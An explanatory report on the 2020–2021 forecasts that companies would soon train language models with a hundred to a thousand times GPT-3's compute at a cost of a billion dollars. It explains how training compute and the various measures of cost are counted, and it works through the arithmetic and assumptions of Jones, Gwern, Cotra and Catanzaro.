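# Forecasts of a rapid jump to billion-dollar training runs after GPT-3, and their outcome

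## GPT-3's training run, and how compute and cost are counted

In May 2020 the American company OpenAI published GPT-3, then the largest language model of its kind. A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train it by running a large body of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Training takes a great deal of computation, or "compute", which costs money. Between July 2020 and the end of 2021, several writers and industry figures predicted that companies or governments would soon train models with a hundred to a thousand times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of a billion dollars or more. Judgments of whether and when that jump came, and what it cost, depend partly on how compute and cost are counted.

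### The model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same design. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia, using Nvidia V100 graphics processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided. After seeing a few examples of a task, such as translation, the finished model could often do it correctly without further training.

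Four months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a language model's error in predicting text follows a power law in the compute used to train it, falling by about a fifth for each hundredfold increase. OpenAI's new runs continued this trend over another hundredfold increase with little or no deviation. The company trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, and the larger models did better at most tasks.

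### Counting compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which means a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues derive a simple rule for how many FLOP a training run takes. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 FLOP. Training also needs a pass backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much as the forward one, so it adds 4 FLOP, and the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

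training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, with the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters, this gives:

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

The rule leaves out the "attention" step, which relates tokens to each other. Brown and colleagues put this step at less than 10% of the total compute for models like these.

OpenAI's papers also use a larger unit, the PFLOP/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-3's training compute was about 3,640 PFLOP/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A "multiple of GPT-3" is another model's training compute divided by GPT-3's.

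How long a training run lasts depends on the number of chips and their speed as well as the FLOP count. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports, based on information from OpenAI, that each V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of the chip's peak. At that speed the run needed roughly 3.55 million chip-hours. The paper's table lists 10,000 chips for 14.8 days, but this is a convention, not a record of the run. The figure of 10,000 came from an Nvidia press release, and the paper notes that 1,000 chips for 20 weeks would have served its calculation equally well.

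These figures cover only the final training run, the one that produced the model's weights. They exclude experiments, failed runs, and the seven smaller versions of GPT-3, which together took about 14% as much compute as the final run.

### Why parameter counts mislead

Developers often publish a model's parameter count but not its training compute. The parameter count is a poor substitute, partly because it leaves out the number of training tokens. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists Apertus-70B with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. The model has fewer than half of GPT-3's parameters, but the rule above gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20 times GPT-3's compute, because it was trained on about 50 times as many tokens.

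The compute needed per token also depends on a model's architecture. GPT-3 and Apertus-70B are dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. A developer can therefore add experts, and so parameters, with almost no increase in compute per token.

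A model with far more parameters than another can need far less compute. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers*, by the Google researchers Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, presented a mixture-of-experts model with 1.57 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts. It needed 890 billion FLOP to process one sequence of text. T5-XXL, an older dense model from Google with only 11 billion parameters, needed 6.3 trillion, seven times as many. Patterson and colleagues put the whole training run of the large Switch Transformer at 8.2 × 10²² FLOP. That was about a quarter of the compute used to train GPT-3, although the model had about nine times as many parameters.

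The rule of 6 still works for such models if one counts only the active parameters, which are the ones the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between 10 and 11 times GPT-3's compute. Using all 671 billion would give about 190 times GPT-3's compute, which would change the verdict on several forecasts. Even careful estimates differ a little. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same model, or about nine times GPT-3's compute. When a model is that close to a threshold, it is safer to call it borderline.

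### Four measures of cost

Cost is harder to define than compute, since "what the model cost" can mean at least four things. To see how much these differ, suppose a company buys 10,000 new chips at $15,000 each and trains one model on them for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. The method and most of the ratios below come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024); the prices are made up but realistic.

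The cluster's purchase price covers all the hardware used for the run. Including servers multiplies the price of the chips by about 1.64, and including the network multiplies it by a further 1.23. That brings the total to about $30,300 per chip, or $303 million for the cluster.

After 90 days, though, the company still owns the cluster. The amortised cost is the share of the hardware's price that the run uses up, plus energy. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value because newer chips offer more performance for the money, at a rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 28% in the first year. Over a short run one can treat the loss as a straight line:

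value lost ≈ value at the start × 0.14 × ln 10 × length of the run in years

For the invented run, this is about 8% of $303 million, or $24 million. Electricity adds roughly $1 million, at 0.66 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The rental cost is what the same chip-hours would cost at cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour, it comes to $43 million. This measure is the easiest to calculate, so it is the most common, but it tends to overstate what large developers pay, because most of them own their chips or have private agreements with a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues estimate that rental costs are on average about twice the amortised costs.

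The development cost covers everything spent to make the model, including experiments, failed runs, data and staff. The same paper estimates that a whole project uses between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final training run, with a median of 2.2. In the four models it examines in detail, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. With the median of 2.2, a staff share of 40% and no payments for data, the invented model would cost about $92 million to develop.

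| Measure | What it counts | The invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | Hardware value used up during the run, plus energy | $25 million |
| Rental cost | The same chip-hours at cloud prices | $43 million |
| Development cost | The final training run, experiments, failed runs, data and staff | $92 million |
| Purchase price of the cluster | All the hardware on which the run takes place | $303 million |

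The highest figure is twelve times the lowest, although both describe the same run. The gap can be wider. For GPT-4, OpenAI's successor to GPT-3, Cottier and colleagues estimate an amortised cost of $40 million and a purchase price of $800 million. The purchase price indicates who can afford to enter the field, while the amortised cost is more useful for judging whether a particular model was worth training.

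These estimates are also rough. For models trained on graphics processors, the purchase prices are accurate to within a factor of two by the same paper's estimate, and the amortised costs only to within a factor of three or four. An estimate of $600 million therefore does not rule out a billion-dollar run.

### What GPT-3 cost

The usual estimate of GPT-3's training cost is about $5 million, based on the price of renting the chips. It comes from Chuan Li's article *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, on the website of the cloud company Lambda. Li assumed that a V100 chip would perform 28 trillion operations a second, calculated that a single chip would need 355 years, and priced that time at $1.50 an hour, which gave $4.6 million for one run. At the speed OpenAI later reported, 24.6 trillion operations a second, the same hourly price gives $5.3 million. The researcher Andy Jones used $5 million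 as the starting point for his July 2020 forecast.

For comparison, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), which appeared a month before GPT-3, put the cost of training a model with 1.5 billion parameters at $80,000 to $1.6 million at cloud prices. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that a bug had left some of their test material in GPT-3's training data, and they write that the cost ruled out training the model again.

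The other three measures give quite different figures for GPT-3. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the amortised cost of hardware over GPT-3's whole development was $4 million. Dividing by their median factor of 2.2 leaves a little under $2 million for the final training run. Hardware made up 47% to 64% of development cost in the models they studied, which suggests that GPT-3 cost between $6 million and $9 million to develop. A V100 sold for about $11,500 in 2018. Buying 10,000 of them, with servers and networking, would have cost around $240 million, if OpenAI used that many.

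A forecast of a "billion-dollar" model is ambiguous because the cost can mean either the price of renting the compute or the price of buying the cluster. A billion dollars was about 200 times the rental cost of training GPT-3, but it may have been only about four times the purchase price of the cluster used.

### Thresholds and dates

This report measures the forecasts against three multiples of GPT-3's training compute. The last column of the table shows what renting each amount would have cost at 2020 prices.

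| Multiple of GPT-3 | Training compute | In PFLOP/s-days | Rental cost at GPT-3's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.14 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 36,400 | $50 million |
| 100 (a hundredfold run) | 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 364,000 | $500 million |
| 1,000 (a thousandfold run) | 3.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.64 million | $5 billion |

The fourth threshold is a billion-dollar run, a final training run that costs at least $1 billion by a stated measure of cost. It is separate from the other three because the price of compute fell. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This is again a rental cost, and according to the report it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It is close to the usual figure for GPT-3, for about ten times the compute. A developer could thus reach a hundredfold run for far less than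 $500 million, so a forecast could be right about the compute but still overestimate the cost.

Developers usually finish training a model some time before announcing it. Patterson and colleagues date the Switch Transformer run to October 2020, three months before the paper came out. When Cottier and colleagues don't know when a run took place, they count back from publication, allowing 60 days for testing and writing up and then the length of the run (their median is 33 days). The delay was much longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and published in March 2023. A prediction that such a model would exist by the end of 2022 is therefore correct if judged by when training ended, but wrong if judged by publication. The end of the run is the fairer test of a forecast about what companies would train, though outsiders could often check it only months later.

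## July 2020: the forecast of runs a hundred times larger within months

In late July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, posted *Are we in an AI overhang?* on LessWrong, a web forum where members often discuss AI risks. He predicted that GPT-3 would lead Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger, "with timelines measured in months".

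Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI but had not done so, because nobody had realised it was possible. Once somebody realised it, the result might be far more capable than anyone expected. His evidence concerned only the gap between what companies could already spend on training a model and what they were spending, and "overhang" refers to that gap from here on.

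### The argument from company budgets

Jones started from the premise that GPT-3 was the first AI system with obvious and immediate economic value. He gave no figures, and in July 2020 this was still a forecast of what customers would pay for. When a reader asked for a source, others pointed to a list of demonstrations and to OpenAI's website, where the company was offering GPT-3 to a first group of outside developers. One of them thought that most of the demonstrations were fun but had no commercial value, though a few of OpenAI's own examples might. On the technology site Slashdot, which copied the opening of the post, a reader dismissed GPT-3 as a glorified autocorrect. Another replied that Jones had claimed an economic effect, not a technical breakthrough.

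Jones had firmer figures for cost. He took the usual estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's training compute and guessed that staff cost another $10 million. He wrote that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital investment. He rounded the three companies' total of $120 billion down to $100 billion. GPT-3's $15 million is 0.015% of the rounded total, and a billion-dollar project would be 1%. He also pointed to Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, which was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

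Spending $1 billion or more on a model a hundred times larger was therefore "entirely plausible right now". Executives only had to stop seeing language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research" and start asking how soon it would turn a profit. The budgets show that the companies could pay, but they are little evidence of how long executives would take to change their minds, and the forecast of "months" depends on that.

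### What a billion dollars would buy

Jones worked out two prices for compute. For the higher one, he assumed Nvidia V100 chips at $10,000 each, running at 30 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 1 PFLOP/s takes 33 chips, or about $333,000 of hardware. Spread over one year, that comes to $913 a day, which he rounded to $1,000 per PFLOP/s-day.

For the lower figure, Jones assumed a gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, that costs $1,000 and performs 125 trillion operations a second. Eight of them reach 1 PFLOP/s for $8,000, or $22 a day, which he rounded to $25. The card's lower price accounts for a factor of ten in the gap between the two figures, and its higher speed for a factor of about four. Jones blamed the price difference on Nvidia's "monopolistic cloud contracts".

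He offered the $25 as a lower bound and doubted that anyone could reach it, since otherwise somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner. His doubt was justified, because the figure assumes that a gaming card runs at its peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI's V100s ran at only about a fifth of theirs. At that fraction of its peak, the gaming card would cost about $110 per PFLOP/s-day. Even DeepSeek-V3, more than four years later, cost roughly $150 per PFLOP/s-day at rental prices.

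The $1,000 figure is also crude because it writes off the full price of the chips in one year and leaves out servers, networking and electricity. Using the ratios of Cottier and colleagues, servers and networking would double the price of the hardware, but the hardware would lose only 28% of its value in the first year, so the amortised cost would be a little over half of Jones's figure. His price is closer to a rental cost. At the $1.50 an hour that Li assumed, renting a V100 for a year costs $13,140.

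The table applies Jones's two prices to several sizes of run.

| Run | PFLOP/s-days | At $1,000 | At $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| Hundredfold run | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1 ZFLOP/s-day | 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Thousandfold run | 3,640,000 | $3.64 billion | $91 million |

Near the end of the post, Jones described a "1000x" model as one that would take 1 ZFLOP/s-day of compute and cost $1 billion. A ZFLOP/s is 10²¹ operations a second, or a million PFLOP/s, so the cost agrees with his higher price. The multiple is wrong, however:

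1,000,000 ÷ 3,640 ≈ 275

The figure of 1,000 works only if one rounds GPT-3's compute down to 1,000 PFLOP/s-days. A thousandfold run would have cost $3.64 billion at his higher price and $91 million at his lower one. Earlier in the post, he had put a hundredfold project at "$1bn or more". At his prices, $1 billion would buy between 275 and 11,000 times GPT-3's compute, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to the size of the model he expected.

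### Seven possible obstacles

Besides money, Jones listed seven things that might hold such projects back, with a rough verdict on each.

He thought there would be enough training data. Following the scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues, he assumed that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute. A run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would then need 300 billion tokens × √1,000, or about 10 trillion. He estimated that the world's 130 million books alone hold more than 10 trillion words, and books are a small part of what people write. Developers later gathered more than 10 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 and Apertus-70B.

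Commoditisation worried Jones a little more. If many companies train similar models, competition drives the profit on each towards zero, and a trained model has no legal protection comparable to a drug patent. A company that foresees this has less reason to spend $1 billion. He doubted that this would matter soon, because the models had so much human work to replace, but he thought it might in the longer term.

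He also dismissed running costs. OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages. Jones assumed the hardware cost five times as much as the electricity, which gave him 500 pages per dollar. He then multiplied the cost by 1,000 and got $2 a page, which he still considered very cheap.

This last calculation conflicts with the one for data. By the rule of 6, if compute rises by a factor of 1,000 and the text by a factor of 32, then parameters also rise by a factor of only 32. The cost of writing a page is proportional to the number of parameters, so it would be about 6 cents. For a page to cost $2, the model would need a thousand times GPT-3's parameters, and training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 32,000 times GPT-3's compute. Jones used "1000x" loosely, for both compute and parameters. The mistake doesn't weaken his verdict, because the running cost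 comes out lower than he feared.

Several obstacles seemed likely to take longer to overcome. GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the standard design the computation needed for the attention step grows with the square of the number of tokens. Jones saw many plausible remedies but thought they might take more than a few months.

Networking was another obstacle, he wrote, because connecting 500,000 V100s is a different challenge from connecting 500. He admitted that he did not know enough about distributed training to judge how serious this was. He thought engineers could probably design algorithms to work around it, but testing them might also take longer than months. A commenter suggested that companies unable to link so many chips could instead train many smaller networks and combine their answers.

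Chip supply is the obstacle hardest to reconcile with Jones's timetable. He estimated that GPT-3 had taken 500 chip-years, or $5 million worth of V100s running for a year, and that this was about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres. He concluded that hundredfold projects at several companies could use up the supply, and that Nvidia would struggle to raise production within months. By his figures, even one hundredfold run lasting a year would use up a whole quarter's sales, or 50,000 chips. Finishing in six months would take 100,000 chips, which would cost $1 billion and equal two quarters' sales.

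Jones was least sure about the scaling law itself. In the paper by Kaplan and colleagues, the predicted error falls faster with compute than the slow growth in training text can support. Two of their trend lines therefore cross at about 10,000 PFLOP/s-days, less than three times GPT-3's compute, and at least one must fail beyond that point. Kaplan and colleagues said this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even the upper figure is only 27 times GPT-3's compute, so a hundredfold run would be well past the crossing.

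Jones suggested that the limit might reflect the short, 1,024-token passages used in the original experiments, but thought it more likely that he had misunderstood something. In the comments, one reader argued that GPT-3 was already close to the limit, so data rather than compute would constrain the next model. Another replied that the crossing point could lie anywhere from 10,000 to a million PFLOP/s-days, and that GPT-3 still followed the trend. Only a larger run could settle the matter, which gave a company considering a billion-dollar run a reason to take smaller steps first.

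### Beyond a thousand times

Jones then asked what would follow a "1000x" model, in a passage he described as "straight-up theorycrafting". His answer depended on such a model being clearly better than people at a wide range of economic work, which he thought plausible. In that case, investors would put in more money, and the largest models might come to absorb a substantial share of the world's output.

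In theory this left room for another factor of 1,000, up to $1 trillion for a model. Jones doubted that markets as they stood could raise so much, and he expected commoditisation to stop them first. He thought spending could pass that limit if AI created companies worth $100 trillion or if nation-states took over the funding. As a precedent for state funding he cited the Apollo programme, which took a share of American output that would amount to about $1 trillion in 2020. He argued that public spending on this scale was possible in principle once a much smaller model had proved valuable, but he did not predict that a government would train a model of that size soon.

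He also mentioned a more extreme scenario, in which the model could design better algorithms and hardware, and the world economy might double in four years. If the "1000x" model did not rival people, he expected progress to slow to the pace of the 2010s.

### Gwern Branwen: enough money, too little belief

The independent writer Gwern Branwen agreed that money was no obstacle, but he had a different explanation for why nobody was spending it. He gave it in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he had "considerably expanded" that month, according to his newsletter *July 2020 News* (2020). He kept revising the essay for years, but its central passage about OpenAI's rivals also appears, almost word for word, in a comment he left under Jones's post.

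The hypothesis of the title is that intelligence comes from training simple neural networks at very large scale, without elaborate designs. Gwern considered GPT-3 cheap by the standards of science, business or the military. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need only thousands of chips and perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold, he thought, would cost no more than a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project, or about $280 million in today's money. He expected further scaling by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

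Gwern also estimated that, if the published trend held, a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce the error in predicting text from about 1.73 to about 1.24 on OpenAI's measure. He wrote that he did not know what new abilities this would bring, and knew of nobody who did. In a footnote he guessed that a person's error would be half of GPT-3's. Matching it would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020. If the largest runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody would train such a model in 2027. If companies instead waited for the price to fall to $1 billion, halving every 16 months, they would have to wait until 2038. The date therefore depended heavily on how much companies were willing to spend. Gwern called his own extrapolation irresponsible.

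Gwern thought OpenAI's rivals lacked that willingness. Google had two large AI laboratories at the time, Google Brain and DeepMind. He argued that Google Brain was too practical and short-term to gamble on scale. It had built GShard, a very large mixture-of-experts model, mostly in the hope of using it in Google Translate. DeepMind expected to reach human-level AI by reproducing the brain one module at a time. It would devote large amounts of compute to a design that already worked, as it had with its game-playing programs, but Gwern did not expect it to risk the company on anything. OpenAI had fewer staff and less secure funding, so it had good reason to stake everything on one idea. He thought its competitors could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions", which they could not buy.

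Gwern's account is compatible with Jones's overhang but removes the reason to expect it to close within months. If money had been the constraint, a cheap and impressive demonstration might have released it quickly. But if research leaders held a mistaken theory of how AI would progress, they could see the demonstration and keep the theory. Gwern noted that this had already happened several times, with critics dismissing each of OpenAI's earlier results as it came out. He thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. He was equally doubtful about a state project, writing that the American military did not even let its developers use the standard machine learning software.

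His evidence was thin in places. He inferred what Google's researchers believed from their publications and from what people in the field wrote on Twitter, and had no inside knowledge of the company's plans. He did name a sign that readers could check, whether organisations outside the small group already training large models would join in. On 26 October 2020 he added that no model had come near GPT-3 in the 152 days since its release. None had even passed the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's earlier Turing-NLG, leaving aside mixture-of-experts models, which he did not consider comparable. By 2022 he judged that both Google laboratories had moved "enormously" towards scaling, so their scepticism lasted longer than the months Jones had expected, but not as long as Gwern had feared.

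### Objections and replies

Gwern's comment was a reply to a reader who had asked why Google, which invented the type of network that GPT-3 uses, had not already trained such a model in private. The reader pointed out that Google's researchers were not stupid and that GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had caused a public stir in 2019. The reader suggested that developers might have had to learn how to train each size before attempting the next. Gwern's theory explains the same facts without any technical barrier, but the reader's suggestion also fits everything known in July 2020. If the reader was right, a single hundredfold jump would be unlikely even for a company that believed in scale.

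Some readers of *Are we in an AI overhang?* doubted that Google would have a use for the model. One wrote that GPT-3 was probably much more expensive than the system that predicted text in Gmail, and that the extra accuracy might not be worth much. Google could sell access to it, the commenter added, but few people there could approve even $15 million, and at least one of them would have to believe in a large market. Another commenter replied that the obvious use was in search and advertising, where GPT-3 could produce numerical summaries of web pages and adverts for Google's existing systems, and that better summaries should be worth billions at Google's size. Someone then pointed out that Google Search already used BERT, a smaller language model of Google's own. Google would therefore have to justify spending a billion dollars by how much a larger model would improve a working product,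 which is a harder case to make than the one Jones had in mind.

A related objection was that Google might be right to wait. Enlarging the AI methods of 1997 would have improved them without making them useful, and a company that paid for the first great model might see competitors catch up before it had earned the money back. The commenter asked whether there was at least a 30% chance of this. The reply was that, even granting the 30%, nobody should refuse to spend a billion dollars for a 70% chance to be first with a technology worth trillions. That argument holds only if being first is profitable, and Jones's own point about commoditisation, that competition would drive profits towards zero, suggests it might not be.

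Other readers discussed how quickly a large company can change direction. One argued that rival executives would wonder why OpenAI had something they lacked, with little need for Jones to prompt them. Someone replied that wondering is much easier than redirecting a company. Anyone in the car industry could have concluded 15 years earlier that the future was electric, the reply went on, yet the traditional manufacturers had barely moved. Another commenter agreed, adding that carmakers had always assumed the change was far enough away to need only a small research programme. This objection bears most directly on the word "months", and nobody in the discussion rebutted it.

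One commenter thought the $5 million figure was too low, because researchers usually train a model many times with different settings. The reply was that OpenAI had trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, and that scaling laws, which predict a large model's performance from small ones, made a single attempt reasonable. This supports the figure as the cost of the final training run, but the development cost would still be higher.

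Some people also worried that the forecast might help bring itself about. One reader feared that Gwern's comment was a persuasive case for competing with OpenAI, which the reader considered more altruistic than most laboratories. A site moderator had similar doubts about promoting the post, but decided that doing so added little risk because many people in machine learning already held the same view.

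### What the forecast left open

Jones gave no probability. His phrases "I think", "entirely plausible" and "plausibly supports" could mean anything from a modest chance to near certainty, and he did not say what would prove him wrong.

He did not set a deadline either. When he withdrew the forecast nine months later, he took 18 months as the upper limit of a timeline "measured in months". Counted from the post, that limit falls at the end of January 2022. It is also unclear what had to happen by then, since a "project" might mean an approved budget, a run in progress or a finished model. His arithmetic assumed a year of training, so a company would have had to secure money and chips in the first six months to have a finished model within 18.

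The word "larger" was also ambiguous, because it could refer to parameters or to compute. A commenter wrote that Google might release a model with a trillion parameters before the end of the year. Google did train one that October, the Switch Transformer, which had nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used a quarter of the compute.

The hundredfold increase is better read as an increase in compute, because Jones's argument was about spending and his prices were for compute. On that reading, for the forecast to come true within the 18 months he later allowed, at least one company had to complete a final training run of 3.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of January 2022. That run would have cost about $364 million at his higher price.

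## August 2020 to December 2021: forecasts with dates and prices

In the year and a half after Jones's post, other people published forecasts with a specific year, price or model size, which made them easier to check than his. Most of those who forecast a billion-dollar training run allowed several years for it.

### A path to $1 billion by 2025

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed spending forecast as part of a larger project. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) forecasts when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra derived the date from two other estimates: how much compute such a model would need, based mostly on comparison with the human brain, and how much a developer would be able and willing to buy each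 year. The draft is dated July 2020, the month of Jones's post, and Cotra shared it publicly in September.

Her benchmark for existing training runs was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the computer game StarCraft II. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. She guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models, perhaps for Google Assistant or Google Translate, for two to eight times as much. GPT-3, with 2.4 times AlphaStar's compute, falls within that range.

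Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the year-by-year figures from the last part of Cotra's report. Cotra thought it "quite likely" that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. She expected the largest run to cost $1 billion by 2025.

These amounts are in 2020 dollars and cover only the compute for the final training run. They are rental costs, because Cotra started from a price of about $1 an hour for renting a V100. The dates refer to the end of a run, whether or not the developer releases the model. An outsider could therefore confirm the forecast from a published model but would struggle to refute it.

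Cotra's price forecast shows how much compute this spending would buy. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. In 2025 a dollar would then buy four times as much:

$10⁹ × (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar) = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The table applies the same calculation to her other dates.

| Date | Spending on the largest run | Implied compute | Multiple of GPT-3 |
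|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | $20 million | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 |
| End of 2021 | $80 million | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 44 |
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,270 |
| 2040 | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 8 million |

On this path, the billion-dollar run and the thousandfold run happen at about the same time. A smooth curve between the 2021 and 2025 figures puts the hundredfold run much earlier, in late 2022, at a cost of about $150 million.

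### Why Cotra expected a fast rise and then a slower one

Cotra's case for a fast rise rested partly on recent growth. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs was doubling every three to four months. Cotra considered $1 billion by 2025 consistent with this trend, but her forecast rises much more slowly. The trend would produce about 15 doublings between July 2020 and the start of 2025, multiplying compute by more than 30,000, whereas her figure for 2025 is about 1,300 times GPT-3's compute. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington later extended the trend more literally and projected $450 million for the largest run of 2021, more than five times Cotra's figure for that year.

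Cotra also thought that companies such as Google had the money, and that several were excited enough about deep learning to spend a few hundred million dollars on experiments that brought in little revenue. As for future revenue, she thought that methods close to those of 2020 could probably automate, or greatly speed up, more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people did, including customer service, routine coding and booking appointments. This was still a guess, though a more specific one than Jones's claim that GPT-3 had obvious economic value.

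For the years after 2025, Cotra worked backwards from what a company might be able to afford in 2040. According to Hadshar, she noted that the leading technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values of nearly $1 trillion, and she thought they could probably borrow up to half of that value. If AI kept improving, these companies' share of the economy would also grow. She concluded that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to build a transformative model. The whole project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run.

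Going from $1 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2040 takes 6.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to two years. She expected spending to eventually reach about 1% of the output of the world's largest economy and then to grow with that economy at 3% a year. She based the 1% limit on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

Cottier examined this reasoning in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) and wrote that Cotra expected the rapid growth of recent years to last until 2025, then slow to roughly the long-term rate of improvement in computer hardware. In her own figures, however, growth slows before 2025. Spending doubles every six months during 2021, then about every ten months until 2025.

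Jones took the low cost of existing runs as a sign that companies had overlooked an opportunity. Cotra argued instead that if a run of AlphaStar's size, or a few orders of magnitude larger, were enough for a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least built models with a massive economic impact. She therefore lowered the probability that any amount of compute below 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough, and lowered it most for the smallest amounts. Hundredfold and thousandfold runs are both below that threshold, so she could expect companies to pay for them without expecting them to transform the economy.

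Her best guess was $1 billion for 2025, but she also gave a conservative forecast of $300 million. In August 2022, after technology companies' share prices fell, she wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than before.

Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave much lower figures that year. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to forecast the compute cost of the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median forecast among the roughly 30 superforecasters who answered was $35 million, and their plausible range ran from $10 million to $70 million.

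Hadshar attributes the gap largely to method. People who gave low figures applied a modest multiplier to current costs, which were stable at about $10 million according to one argument. Those who gave high figures chose an anchor, such as a company's budget or the cost of a past megaproject, and assumed that spending would rise quickly towards it. Anchors, which both Cotra and Jones used, give little information about timing, while multipliers do not account for a sudden change in what companies want to buy.

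### What a billion dollars of compute time would mean

In early 2021 Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, gave an interview for the article *The Billion Dollar AI Problem That Just Keeps Scaling*. He thought it entirely possible that in five years (early 2026) a company could invest $1 billion in compute time to train a single language model.

Catanzaro said that such spending "could make sense" but did not predict that any company would do it. A billion-dollar run before the deadline would prove him right, though he could still be right without one, because a company might have been able to justify the run and chosen not to do it.

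He reasoned from the value of the product, whereas Jones and Cotra had started from budgets. He saw GPT-3 as a step towards a general-purpose tool and noted how closely the abilities of such models tracked their scale. He therefore thought a single model might be worth several billion dollars, which would justify spending one billion on it. He expected early uses in games and entertainment, where a written description could become an image, a video or a virtual world. He was less sure how large businesses would use the models but trusted that they would find ways to earn back the money. Nvidia sells the chips for such runs, so he had a commercial interest in the forecast, though he also led a team that trained large language models.

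The article tests the figure against Selene, Nvidia's own supercomputer, which then had 280 servers, each with eight A100 chips, the successor to the V100. The machine would cost about $85 million at list price, assuming $199,000 per server and 35% of the total for networking and storage. Renting the same capacity from Amazon for three years would cost $241 million at the hourly price, or $85 million with a three-year commitment. A company would need 12 times Selene's capacity to reach $1 billion. An editor's note adds that Nvidia had recently doubled the machine, so six of the larger version would be enough.

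This calculation covers three years of continuous training and retraining, much longer than a single run. It also switches between the price of compute time and the price of hardware. The difference between the two can be calculated from the speed Catanzaro's team later achieved, 502 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 3,072 A100s, or 163 trillion per chip. The table assumes that a much larger cluster could match that speed per chip.

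| What the $1 billion pays for | Compute | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 12 original Selenes, used for a 90-day run | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 110 |
| A100s rented from Amazon at the hourly price | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 460 |
| A cluster of 12 original Selenes, used for three years | 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,300 |

The middle row is closest to Catanzaro's words, because he spoke of compute time. On the first reading, a company would need only a run a hundred times as large to meet the forecast.

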